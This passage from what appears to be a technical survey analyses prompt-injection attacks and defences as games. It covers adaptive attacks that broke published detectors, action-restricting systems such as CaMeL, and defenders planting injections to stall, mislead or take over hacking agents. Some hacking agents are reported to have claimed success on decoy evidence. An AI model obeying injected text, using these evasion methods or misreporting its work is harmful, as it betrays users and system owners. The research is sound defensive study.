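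Liu and colleagues acknowledge the exception in the last row. If the attacker wants the application to do its usual task but reach the wrong answer, the attacker doesn't need to include an instruction. For example, someone who wants a good verdict on a bad film can add words that push the model towards "positive". The detection model has no competing task, so it repeats the key.

### What it costs to move first

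A small example with invented numbers illustrates the disadvantage of a fixed detector. The defender has two detectors, and the attacker has two attacks. Detector 1 stops attack A 90% of the time and attack B 20% of the time. Detector 2 stops them 30% and 80% of the time. The attacks therefore succeed at these rates:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector 1** | 10% | 80% |
| **Detector 2** | 70% | 20% |

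An attacker that knows which detector the defender uses will choose attack B against detector 1 and succeed 80% of the time, or attack A against detector 2 and succeed 70% of the time. So if the defender always uses the same detector and the attacker knows which one, the attacker succeeds at least 70% of the time.

Now suppose the defender picks a detector at random for each text, using detector 1 with probability *p*. The success rates are

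attack A: 10*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 − 60*p*

attack B: 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 60*p*.

They are equal when 120*p* = 50, so *p* = 5/12 and both are 45%. The attacker can do no better even if it knows this probability. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite zero-sum game where the players may randomise, the order in which they announce their mixtures makes no difference. A predictable defender does 25 points worse, at 70% instead of 45%.

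The gap is even wider with a fixed test set. If testers use only attack A, detector 1 lets through 10% of attacks and looks excellent. The attacker has moved first in that test, but after release the attacker can switch to attack B, which detector 1 lets through 80% of the time.

DataSentinel trains a single detection model, so it is a fixed detector in this sense. Its random key gives little protection against text that still lets the detection model repeat any key.

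Repeated attempts weaken the randomised defence. If the defender picks a detector at random for each attempt, the attacker succeeds at least once in two attempts about 70% of the time, and at least once in five about 95% of the time. A defender who picks a detector once and keeps it does worse, because the attacker can learn from failure. After attack A fails, the defender is more likely to be using detector 1, so the attacker switches to attack B. This raises the chance of at least one success in two attempts to 78.5%.

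A new attack can succeed more often. Suppose attack C gets past each detector 90% of the time. It then succeeds 90% of the time whatever *p* is, so the 45% figure no longer applies. The defender could run both detectors on every text and block anything that either flags, though this would cause more false alarms. If the detectors' errors were independent, attacks A and B would succeed only 7% and 16% of the time, but attack C would still succeed 81% of the time.

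### Attackers who study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Ten were aimed at prompt injection, or at both injection and jailbreaking, and two at jailbreaking alone. The automated attacks used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work and placed no artificial limit on computing power. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

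| Defence | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO (for jailbreaks) | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% |
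| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 95% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden test | Every case tested |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign, for example, reported 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents that call tools. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

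One test of DataSentinel used sentiment analysis and spam detection, with one as the application's task and the other as the attacker's. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning evaded the detector every time, and the application's model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The exception that Liu and colleagues had acknowledged does not cover this failure, because the two tasks were different. In their own test with spam detection as the application's task and sentiment analysis as the attacker's, DataSentinel had missed only 1% of injections. The successful injections reframed the application's task instead of openly replacing it.

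Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags tool calls that appear in both runs. An attacker with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Knowing the defence therefore added 19 percentage points, but most of the attacker's success didn't depend on it.

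People remained better attackers than software. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but these counts don't give success rates. The group's success is also weak evidence of any one person's chances.

These results approximate the worst case and don't measure how often a typical attacker would succeed. In the filter tests, the automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that combining several didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

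### Attackers with less information

Later studies tested whether an attacker needs that much access. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write payloads, using 100 examples from one benchmark, and tested it on thirteen. The attacking model could query the defended model and see its output, but not its internals. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded in 87% of single attempts, compared with 4% to 7% for fixed attacks.

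The same attacker trained with a standard reinforcement learning method reached only 5%. Most of its early payloads failed, so it had little to learn from and ended up repeating the few that had worked. Yin and colleagues changed the training to keep the payloads varied and give more weight to rare successes. An evaluator who used only the standard method would have reported a strong defence. The same problem could affect the test of CoER's finished defender.

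Yin and colleagues also compared several defences on usefulness, measured as the accuracy of the model's answers when nobody attacks. Both attack columns are averages over the thirteen benchmarks.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | ASR, one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 89% | 96% |
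| DataFilter | 63% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 52% | 63% |

Three defences that leave the model unchanged (two reminders in the prompt and a tool that removes suspected injections) lowered accuracy by at most one point but let 91% to 92% of attempts through. DataSentinel stopped more attacks but lowered accuracy by 19 points, which suggests that it raised many more false alarms than in its original tests. Liu and colleagues had warned that it may flag harmless instructions in ordinary text, and the new benchmarks include long documents that might contain such instructions.

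Allowing ten attempts against DataSentinel instead of one raised the attack's success rate by only 11 percentage points from 52%. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. The detector must therefore block some cases nearly every time and miss others nearly every time. When the same weakness decides every attempt, repeating an attack helps less than the two-detector example implies. However, all ten payloads came from one trained attacker, and a different attacker might succeed where this one always failed.

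*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker still less information. The attacker receives only the number of times a payload succeeded, with no details of the defence in place or what the user will ask. A large language model uses earlier results to write a new payload, and the process stops after six rounds. The researchers tested ten defences with five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, switching from AgentDojo's standard fixed attack to AutoDojo raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's filter.

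The attack success rate against PIGuard was 0% for a fixed attack, 28% in AutoDojo, 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues and 82% in PISmith. The models and tasks also varied, so differences between the attackers don't explain the whole range. Even so, an operator who has only the 0% figure knows very little about how well PIGuard will work after deployment.

The attack's success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that state the action and all its details from requests that leave details to a document (such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file) and requests that leave the action itself open (such as doing everything on a to-do list). With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard was 17.3% when the request was complete and 54.2% when the action was open. When the action is open, the agent has to look in the text for things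 to do, so an injected action can pass for ordinary content. An average ASR hides this difference, and users who delegate more work to agents will make more open requests.

### Why a minimax objective is not a guarantee

DataSentinel's objective calls for the best attack of all, but its training uses the best one that a short search could find. Let *L*(*g*, *x*) be the attacker's payoff from text *x* against detector *g*, and let *S* be the set of texts that the search considers. Then

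max over *x* in *S* of *L*(*g*, *x*) ≤ max over all *x* of *L*(*g*, *x*).

The search may not even find the maximum within *S*. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true maximum, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Exploitability measured on a limited pool of strategies had the same problem.

In DataSentinel, *S* is small because the contaminated text always has the same form, one string has to serve every pair of tasks, and all the training tasks are summarization tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the form may weaken the attacker, but point to a test in which the attacker rewrote the whole text. That attacker also used GCG, for 50 steps. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG's standard setting is 500 steps, and gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable. So the test attacker probably shared some of the training attacker's weaknesses. The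 attacker that defeated DataSentinel used reinforcement learning instead.

Nasr and colleagues draw a related lesson from image recognition, where training produced real robustness only when the attack adapted to the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack used there. DataSentinel also adapts its attack during training, which explains its good results against similar attacks, but those results don't show that it can resist other kinds of injected text.

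In the two-detector example, the 45% limit is exact for attacks A and B and for any mixture of them, but it doesn't cover attack C. A claim about all attacks would need an argument that holds for every text an attacker could write, and no number of failed attacks can provide one. Nasr and colleagues say that an experiment can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

### Limiting what an injected agent can do

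A defender can avoid some of this problem by limiting what the agent may do after reading an injection, rather than trying to recognise the injection. The attacker still moves second and can still write any text, but can cause fewer harmful outcomes.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. As Yin and colleagues describe it, the system extracts the control flow (which steps the program takes) and the data flow (where each piece of information may go) from the user's request. It then enforces security policies that keep untrusted data from changing the program's steps. For instance, if a recruiter asks an agent to score a CV, the steps might be to open the file and record a score. An instruction in the CV to email the applicant database can't add an email step, however persuasive it is.

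In AutoDojo, three such defences held up best. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall. Progent restricts which tool calls an agent may make, and AutoDojo's attacker succeeded against it 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, which Ma and several colleagues also developed, accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value to the user. There is also a structural argument for CaMeL and ROPE, which is that rewording a payload doesn't change where its contents came from, but this argument holds only if the policies are correct.

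A restriction is weaker if a language model helps to enforce it. DRIFT, another system of this type, uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. AutoDojo more than doubled the fixed attack's success rate against DRIFT on every model tested, though only from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked mainly by restricting the agent's actions, so these systems have not been tested against the strongest attackers discussed here.

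#### Three formal games

*AgentSecBench* makes the difference between recognising and restricting precise. Its definition of security compares two untrusted texts, one harmless and one written by an adversary, that contain the same permitted information. An agent is secure if swapping one for the other changes the probability of a violation by no more than a small amount *ε*, for every adversary with realistic computing power. The three games apply this definition to different kinds of violation:

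- In the instruction game, the earlier example, a document asks the model for a marker string.
- In the confidentiality game, the retrieved text includes another customer's record, and the model must not reveal a secret string in it.
- In the capability game, a tool's output names a forbidden action, and the model must not propose it.

The framework also records whether the defence removed the forbidden item before the model read the text. If it did, the model can produce the item only by chance, which is very unlikely for a random string. This holds for every payload, so removal is a guarantee against all attacks, but only for the removed item. A warning or a delimiter leaves the item in the text, so the defence depends on the model not producing it.

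A further check can reject forbidden actions before they run. Let *u* be the probability that the forbidden item stays visible, *δ* the probability that the model invents it when it is hidden, and *r* the probability that the final check misses a forbidden proposal. The probability that a forbidden action runs is at most

*r* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)*δ*].

If *u* is 10%, *δ* is 1% and *r* is 5%, the limit is about 0.5%. The formula already assumes that the model always obeys a visible payload, so an attacker can't raise the limit by wording the payload more persuasively for the model. Better wording could raise *r*, though, if the final check is itself a language model. Using ordinary code to check actions against a list of permitted ones avoids that weakness.

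*AgentSecBench* tested six defences on two small models. Each violation rate below comes from 16 attacked runs, and the usefulness score measures whether answers to unattacked tasks contain the expected words.

| Defence | Instruction violations | Secrets revealed | Forbidden actions proposed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19% | 94% | 0.361 |
| Delimiters | 6% | 56% | 69% | 0.335 |
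| Pattern filter | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0.361 |
| Removing other customers' secrets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.361 |
| Removing forbidden tools | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0.361 |
| Combination | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.335 |

Each restriction stopped the violation it was designed for but did not help elsewhere. We can learn little from the instruction game because the undefended models never failed it. The zeros for the combination are also weak evidence, because the defence removed the exact strings that the scoring program searched for, and the program would count a paraphrased secret as safe. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence.

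#### What the restrictions cost

The restrictions barely reduced usefulness in *AgentSecBench*. The combination lowered it by 0.026, the same amount as delimiters alone, so the combination's delimiters may account for the drop. But these tests specify in advance which records and tools are permitted. A working agent has to infer this from the user's request, and when it infers wrongly, it blocks legitimate work.

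AutoDojo gives a better idea of how much defences interfere with ordinary work. On four of the five models, CaMeL reduced the share of unattacked tasks that the agent completed more than any other defence did. DRIFT reduced it by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and about 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7. The filters PIGuard and Protect AI cut completion by a quarter to a half on every model. Open-ended requests are especially hard to restrict. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often permit only reading, which blocks both the attack and the user's task.

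Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose a share *q* of tasks contains an injection, and each successful attack does as much harm as *h* completed tasks do good. A restriction pays for itself if

*q* × *h* × (fall in ASR) > (fall in the share of tasks completed).

With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, a fall of 44.7 points. If Progent lowers task completion by 7 points, it is worth using only when *qh* exceeds 0.07/0.447, or about 0.16. When one task in a hundred contains an injection, a successful attack must therefore do more harm than about 16 completed tasks do good. For DRIFT, the figure is about 39. The harm from an attack would easily exceed both thresholds for an agent that can send money, but might not for one that sorts newsletters. The calculation treats *q* as fixed, although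 a restriction that made attacks unprofitable would deter some attackers and so lower *q*.

Restrictions can't prevent harm through actions that the agent needs for its job. The recruiter's agent has to record a score that depends on the CV, so an applicant's hidden text may still raise that score without adding a forbidden step. Yin and colleagues note a similar limit for question answering and summarisation, where these systems have no clearly defined tool calls to control. In those tasks the attacker may only want a false answer, and DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks of that kind in its own tests.

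## When the attacker is the agent and the defender injects

The owner of a system can defend it against a hacking agent by planting prompt injections in the text that the agent reads while breaking in. Two groups proposed this defence in October 2024. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, catalogued ways to mislead hacking agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, described the contest as a game and built a system called Mantis to play the defender.

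The order of moves is different here because a defender usually has to prepare injections before knowing which agent will attack, whereas someone injecting a deployed agent can study it first. Both groups also released their tools publicly, so an attacker can test an agent against those tools in advance.

### The rules of the Mantis game

The attacker is an LLM agent that knows only the target machine's IP address. It has to find a way in and achieve a goal, such as opening a command shell or stealing data, within a limited number of actions. The defender runs software on the target but doesn't know which model the agent uses, the agent's goal or how it will attack. The defender also doesn't know the machine's vulnerabilities, so it can't patch them beforehand. Its sabotage goal, chosen in advance, is either to stall the agent indefinitely or to take over the computer the agent runs on.

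| | Sabotage succeeds | Sabotage fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent achieves its goal** | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| **Agent fails** | Defender wins | Neither wins |

The defender has to do two things to win, so the attacker can fail without the defender winning. Pasquini and colleagues note that a game with no winner could count as a partial win for the defender. Most owners would be content with that, since nobody broke into their machine, so the defender's win rate understates how well the machine was protected. The top row also obscures a difference between outcomes, since an attacker who steals a file but loses control of its own computer may well be worse off than before. With numerical payoffs, the game would be general-sum, but Pasquini and colleagues assign none and don't compute an equilibrium. Their experiments measure how one defence performs against existing agents.

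### Decoys and hidden text

Mantis places fake services beside the real ones. In the main experiments, these were a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with an obvious database flaw. Both weaknesses are common in hacking exercises, which are an important source of language models' security knowledge, so agents tend to try them early.

When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis adds a payload to the decoy's next reply. By then, the defender has some evidence that the visitor is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer after making progress. The payload presents its instruction as the next step of the attack, which worked better than openly telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Formatting codes hide the payload in a terminal or browser, so a person is unlikely to see it, but the agent reads the raw text.

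To stall an agent, Mantis leads it into a fake file system that creates new folders as the agent opens them. The agents in the experiments kept opening deeper folders and never backed out. The defender can also list thousands of folders at each level, which fills the agent's context and raises the attacker's bill for using the model. To achieve the more aggressive goal, the payload gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine.

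### Results on easy targets

Pasquini and colleagues tested the hacking agents AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and a version of PentestGPT that they had modified to work without a human. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except HackingBuddyGPT, which ran only on GPT-4o. The targets were three "very easy" practice machines from the training site HackTheBox. Each machine contains a flag, a secret string that an attacker can read only by breaking in. The agents had up to 30 rounds per attack, and a round could include several commands. The main results cover 45 combinations of agent, model, target, decoy and sabotage goal, with ten runs of each.

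Without a defence, the agents captured the flag in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they did so in less than 3% of runs, and the defender achieved its sabotage goal in about 95%.

The easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, because the agent broke into an undefended machine after about 5.6 actions on average, and the decoy had to divert it before then. On two more difficult machines, the modified PentestGPT failed in all five attempts without Mantis. Mantis sabotaged every attack on those machines, but those attacks would have failed anyway.

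Sabotage failed mainly when the agent couldn't exploit the decoy. An agent would get the database attack wrong a few times, move on to another service and never receive the payload. In 30 runs of AutoPenAgent with GPT-4o against the web decoy, the defender took over the agent's machine 25 times, the agent never captured the flag, and the other five runs had no winner. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, needed an average of 12 to 15 rounds against the same decoy, and the defender's success rate fell to 80%. The file server decoy worked better because an agent only had to log in.

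### Misleading an agent without giving it orders

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues rely more on false information. Their 2024 paper lists 28 techniques for preventing, detecting or delaying an attack. They tested each one both as an injection and as a "lure", which influences the agent without overriding its instructions. The highest success rate they reported was 90%, which isn't comparable with Mantis's average.

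Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) followed up with *Cloak, Honey, Trap* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The paper presents 15 defensive techniques, only one of which requires prompt injection, and a tool called CHeaT that plants the defensive text. The researchers model the contest as a Stackelberg game in which the defender first plants text in places such as file names, logs and web page comments, and the agent then explores the network for any number of steps. The defender succeeds by stopping the agent, delaying it long enough for people to respond, or detecting it. In this game, a human can't take over from the agent during the attack. As with Mantis, the outcomes have no numerical payoffs and the researchers don't solve for an equilibrium.

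Some of the planted text gives the wrong software version or claims that a machine has no known flaws. Some makes the agent waste time on useless leads. PentestGPT followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the bottom in each of 20 trials. Other text hides useful information among irrelevant material. Adding irrelevant tasks to PentestGPT's to-do list reduced its accuracy at choosing the one obviously valuable task from 100% to about 20% after 10,000 tokens. Defenders can also exploit a model's safety training by planting text that makes the model refuse to continue.

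Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested most of the techniques separately, using 4,233 altered files, pages and program outputs, three hacking agents and four models. On average, the techniques succeeded 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. For false information, success meant that the agent copied the claim into its notes, which is easier to achieve than stopping an attack.

Adding an injection helped a few techniques but generally lowered success, often because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation. In a test of the strongest combinations with GPT-4o, when the agent had no protection, the success rate was 70% for text with an injection and 63% for text without one. Standard protections against injection lowered the first rate to 56–61% and raised the second to 70–72%. An agent can learn to distrust orders from a target, but it can't ignore everything the target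 sends, because it needs that information to attack.

To test complete attacks, the researchers ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 capture-the-flag machines, which work like the HackTheBox targets. It attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted texts. No defended run found a way in, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 100% success for the defence. But the undefended agent broke in and gained full control on only five machines, and on the two hardest it completed no stage of the attack. The defence's effect is clearest on the eight machines where the undefended agent found an entry point at least once.

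### Newer agents are harder to fool

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* both tested models from 2024. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) still reported a 100% success rate for 14 variants of injection against security agents. Results from 2026 depend much more on the model and on how the agent is built.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, built a decoy that adapts its replies to the attacking agent's requests and tries to get the agent to reveal the API key it uses to access its language model. They tested eight agents with two models each and ran each combination three times. The agents succeeded against the real target in 95.8% of runs without a defence and 79.2% of runs with AgentTrap, and the decoy captured a key in 18.8%.

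All nine captured keys came from two agents running DeepSeek models. Three other agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 and never revealed a key, because the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Another agent, Strix, ran its hacking tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that had no access to the key. Telling a model to be careful was less effective. CAI, one of the two agents that revealed keys, explicitly instructs its model to check the target's responses for malicious content. Three runs per combination are too few to compare individual agents, but the sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the sample size, because an agent can't reveal a key it can't access.

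Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentSnare* whether planted text still stops an attack. They ran PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 against 15 vulnerable web applications. The planted-text defence combined 13 items of the kinds used by Mantis and CHeaT. They counted each of the 60 model–application pairs as exploited if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

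| Defence | Pairings exploited, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 13 planted items | 29 |
| Cowrie, a fake command shell with scripted replies | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, a fake shell with replies from a language model | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The planted items made no difference to the total for any of the four models. The agents ignored six of them, including the injections, because they were unrelated to what the agents were investigating. They dropped five more after one or two checks. In the other two cases, they continued an attack they had already confirmed would work. Mantis sends its injection only after an agent has exploited a decoy, so this test doesn't directly replicate it. Still, a single planted lie is much weaker against an agent that checks what it reads.

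AgentSnare is designed to keep its deception consistent. When an agent looks for a file or database record that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits the agent's search so far. Ordinary software stores it so that later commands give matching results. The small model was trained on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed several decoys, a simulated attacker reacted to each, and the decoy that held the attacker's attention best went into the training data. This approximates a best response to the simulated attacker, looking one step ahead.

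The four real models sent half of all their tool calls to the decoy, even though they could still reach the real application. In 648 of the 724 valid reports in which an agent claimed to have finished its task, the agent mistakenly relied on evidence from the decoy.

A defender who adapts during the attack does not have to commit to everything in advance, but adapting can be expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that writing decoys with a frontier model would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per attack, so an attacker could use up the defender's budget by sending many agents. AgentSnare avoids these fees by running its small model on a single local graphics card.

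They also tested Rouxii, an agent that looks for signs of deception and changes its plan when it finds them. With GPT-5.4 as its model, Rouxii exploited three of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when AgentSnare protected them. It was more cautious about claiming success, though, since 78% of its claims relied on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for PentestGPT with the same model. AgentSnare had only three successes to prevent, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop a stronger agent of this kind.

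*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that prompt injection remained unsolved and that models resisted it less as the attacking model became stronger. But the attackers in that study could learn from earlier attempts, while a defender trying to inject an intruding agent may meet it only once.

### Hardening or speed

An attacker who knows about these traps can make an agent more suspicious. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on PentestGPT with GPT-4o, including these:

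| How the attacker hardened the agent | Harmless texts wrongly avoided | Planted texts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | – | 84% |
| Showing it similar traps | 8% | 74% |
| Simple text classifier | 6% | 70% |
| Majority vote of several methods | 25% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 49% | 11% |
| Larger text classifier | 66% | 5% |
| System prompt describing the traps | 94% | 1% |

The methods that avoided most traps also made the agent avoid a large share of harmless text, some of which it would need for the attack. The majority vote was the best compromise, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that ten traps would still catch that agent 78% of the time. That figure may be too high because it assumes the traps succeed or fail independently, and repeated attacks on DataSentinel gained less than independent attempts would have. The test texts were rephrased training examples,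 which made the hardened agents' job easier than it would be against new traps.

A simple comparison shows when hardening is worth the trouble. Suppose an attacker has a long list of targets, and a share *d* of them have traps. A fast agent attacks one target per hour. It gains 1 from each target without traps and loses *ℓ* at each target with them. A hardened agent needs *k* hours per target, including any time a person spends supervising it, and succeeds with probability *h* whether or not there are traps. The average payoffs per hour are

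fast agent: (1 − *d*) − *dℓ* = 1 − *d*(1 + *ℓ*)

hardened agent: *h*/*k*.

The fast agent does better as long as

*d* < (1 − *h*/*k*)/(1 + *ℓ*).

If hardening doubles the time per target and makes the agent miss a quarter of its opportunities, then *k* = 2, *h* = 0.75 and the hardened agent earns 0.375 per hour. If a trap only wastes the hour, *ℓ* is 0 and hardening is worthwhile when more than 62.5% of targets have traps. If the attacker loses the value of four successful attacks to each trap, perhaps because the defender takes over the attacker's computer, hardening is worthwhile when more than 12.5% of targets have them.

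Striking back therefore makes fast, careless attacks unprofitable much sooner than stalling does. But an attacker can avoid most of the extra loss by running the agent in a sandbox, which need not slow the agent down. Pasquini and colleagues expect knowledgeable attackers to do this, and Strix already does. Sandboxing brings *ℓ* back near 0 and the threshold back to about 62.5%.

In this example, the defender's lasting benefit is that attackers who harden their agents earn 0.375 per hour instead of 1. Pasquini and colleagues similarly argue that defences like Mantis may force attackers to bring back human supervisors, making large-scale automated attacks more expensive. The benefit depends on hardening continuing to reduce the agent's performance. If a newer model resists traps without losing speed and misses only 5% of opportunities, *k* is 1 and *h* is 0.95. Hardening then becomes worthwhile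 once 5% of targets have traps, and the attacker still earns 0.95 per hour.

The AgentTrap results suggest that some attackers are already close to this. Agents running Claude models succeeded against the real target in 17 of 18 runs without a defence and 16 of 18 with AgentTrap, and gave up no keys. AgentSnare did much better against recent models, so the defender still has an advantage, but it now seems to come from maintaining a convincing false environment, which takes more work than planting a few lines of text.

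### Objections to striking back

The most serious objection is that a defender who takes control of the agent's computer may be breaking into another victim's system, because attackers often work through machines they have hijacked or rented. Pasquini and colleagues mention using the captured machine as a way into the attacker's wider network, which could spread the harm. Taking control of someone else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, and having been attacked first is generally not a defence.

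Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that these legal and ethical problems limit where anyone could use a counterattack. They ran their tests in isolated environments and offer stalling as the more general defence. A defender who stalls acts only on its own machine, although stalling still runs up costs for whoever pays for the agent. Capturing an API key, as AgentTrap does, falls between counterattacking and stalling. The defender never enters the other machine, but using the key would spend money that might belong to a third party. Reporting the key to the model's provider would be safer, since the provider could cancel it and investigate the account.

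Traps can also catch honest agents, such as those run by an authorised security tester, a search engine or the defender. All three systems try to limit this. Mantis sends its payload only after a visitor exploits a decoy. AgentTrap puts its decoys at addresses that normal use of the application never reaches, and waits for signs of a sustained attack before asking for a key. CHeaT's rules require that planted text neither break the system nor confuse legitimate users.

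These precautions were designed mainly for human users. People don't see text hidden in a web page comment, but an assistant that reads the page's source code does. A planted log entry reporting that the system has no vulnerabilities might mislead the company's own monitoring agent. Mantis also treats an anonymous login to its file server as an exploit, but many public file servers allow anonymous logins, so an honest agent collecting public files could trigger the payload.

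How much this matters depends on what the trap does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 visiting agents are malicious, and the decoy catches all of them along with 1% of the honest agents. It then catches 100 malicious agents and 99 honest ones, so a caught agent is about as likely to be honest as malicious. If acting against an honest agent does *b* times as much harm as acting against a malicious one does good, the defender should act only when the probability that the agent is malicious exceeds *b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 1, which might be true of stalling, the threshold is 50%, and the probability for a caught agent is just above it. When *b* is 10, as it might be for taking over a computer, the threshold is about 91%.

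A human attacker can also take over when an agent gets stuck. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reply that forcing a person to step in is a success for the defender, because the attacker loses the speed that made the agent useful. They add that hidden text makes it hard for that person to work out what went wrong. This reply applies better to an attacker working through thousands of targets than to one who wants a particular company's data and can spend a day on it.

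## Language models as players that reason about their opponent

Some researchers leave the strategy to the language model, which reasons in text about what its opponent will do and then acts. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) sets out a theory of such players for games in which one side moves first. A player chooses a prompt rather than an action, and its model turns the prompt into behaviour.

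### From a prompt to an action

The first mover is a sender and the other player is a receiver. Each has private information and a language model with fixed weights. The game goes as follows:

1. The sender uses its private information *I_A* to choose a prompt *x*.
2. The sender's model writes a message *m* with probability *γ_A*(*m* | *I_A*, *x*).
3. The receiver reads *m*, combines it with its own private information *I_D*, and writes a prompt *y*.
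4. The receiver's model picks an action *d* with probability *γ_D*(*d* | *m*, *I_D*, *y*).
5. The message and the action determine both payoffs.

A prompt describes a way of reasoning, for example how many steps to think ahead or which rules of thumb to use. When the model stands in for a person, the prompt might also include inattention or bias. Both probabilities also depend on what the models learned in training and on any documents they retrieve.

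These players can choose only among the behaviours that some prompt produces, whereas a classical player can choose any action with any probability. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), a companion paper, Zhu notes that their play may look suboptimal compared with an ordinary equilibrium, and that an equilibrium in single prompts may not exist. The audit game has no such equilibrium if the defender has only two prompts, one that makes its model audit half of the documents and one that makes it audit 90%. When the audit rate is 50%, the attacker always injects, so the defender switches to the 90% prompt, but then the attacker stops and the defender prefers the 50% prompt again. The defender can reach the equilibrium audit rate of 2/3 only by picking a prompt at random, using the 50% prompt with probability 7/12.

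### Two kinds of equilibrium

Zhu defines a reasoning equilibrium as a pair of prompts, one for each player, where each is that player's best choice given the other. The behavioural equilibrium is the resulting pair of probability distributions over messages and actions, which an observer could see. This definition assumes that the sender knows the receiver's model, information and way of reasoning, but few attackers know all three.

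The conjectural equilibrium drops this assumption. The sender has a family of guesses about how the receiver responds to each message, and the equilibrium consists of a prompt and a guess. The prompt must be the sender's best choice if the guess is right. The guess must be closer to the receiver's actual behaviour than any other in the family, averaged over the messages that the sender actually sends. (Zhu measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

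A sender can be in equilibrium while holding badly wrong beliefs about messages it never sends, because the equilibrium only requires correct predictions about the messages it does send. Suppose it believes that the receiver will click on an urgent email 30% of the time and on a plain one 10% of the time, when the true rates are 30% and 50%. The sender sends only urgent emails, its prediction for those is correct, and it never discovers that plain ones would work better. Attackers who experiment, like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, don't stay in this equilibrium for long.

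### The spearphishing example

Zhu illustrates the theory with spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent email for one particular person. The sender knows that its target is a professor with a pending grant application. It fills in a prompt template with a tone, a supposed sender, a requested action and a reason. The receiver, also a language model, has a template for prompts about whether the email is authentic. It then either clicks a link or ignores the email. The sender's payoff is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The sender guesses what kind of receiver it faces, such as one who responds to deadlines, one who defers to authority, one who relies on superficial cues or one who avoids unfamiliar links.

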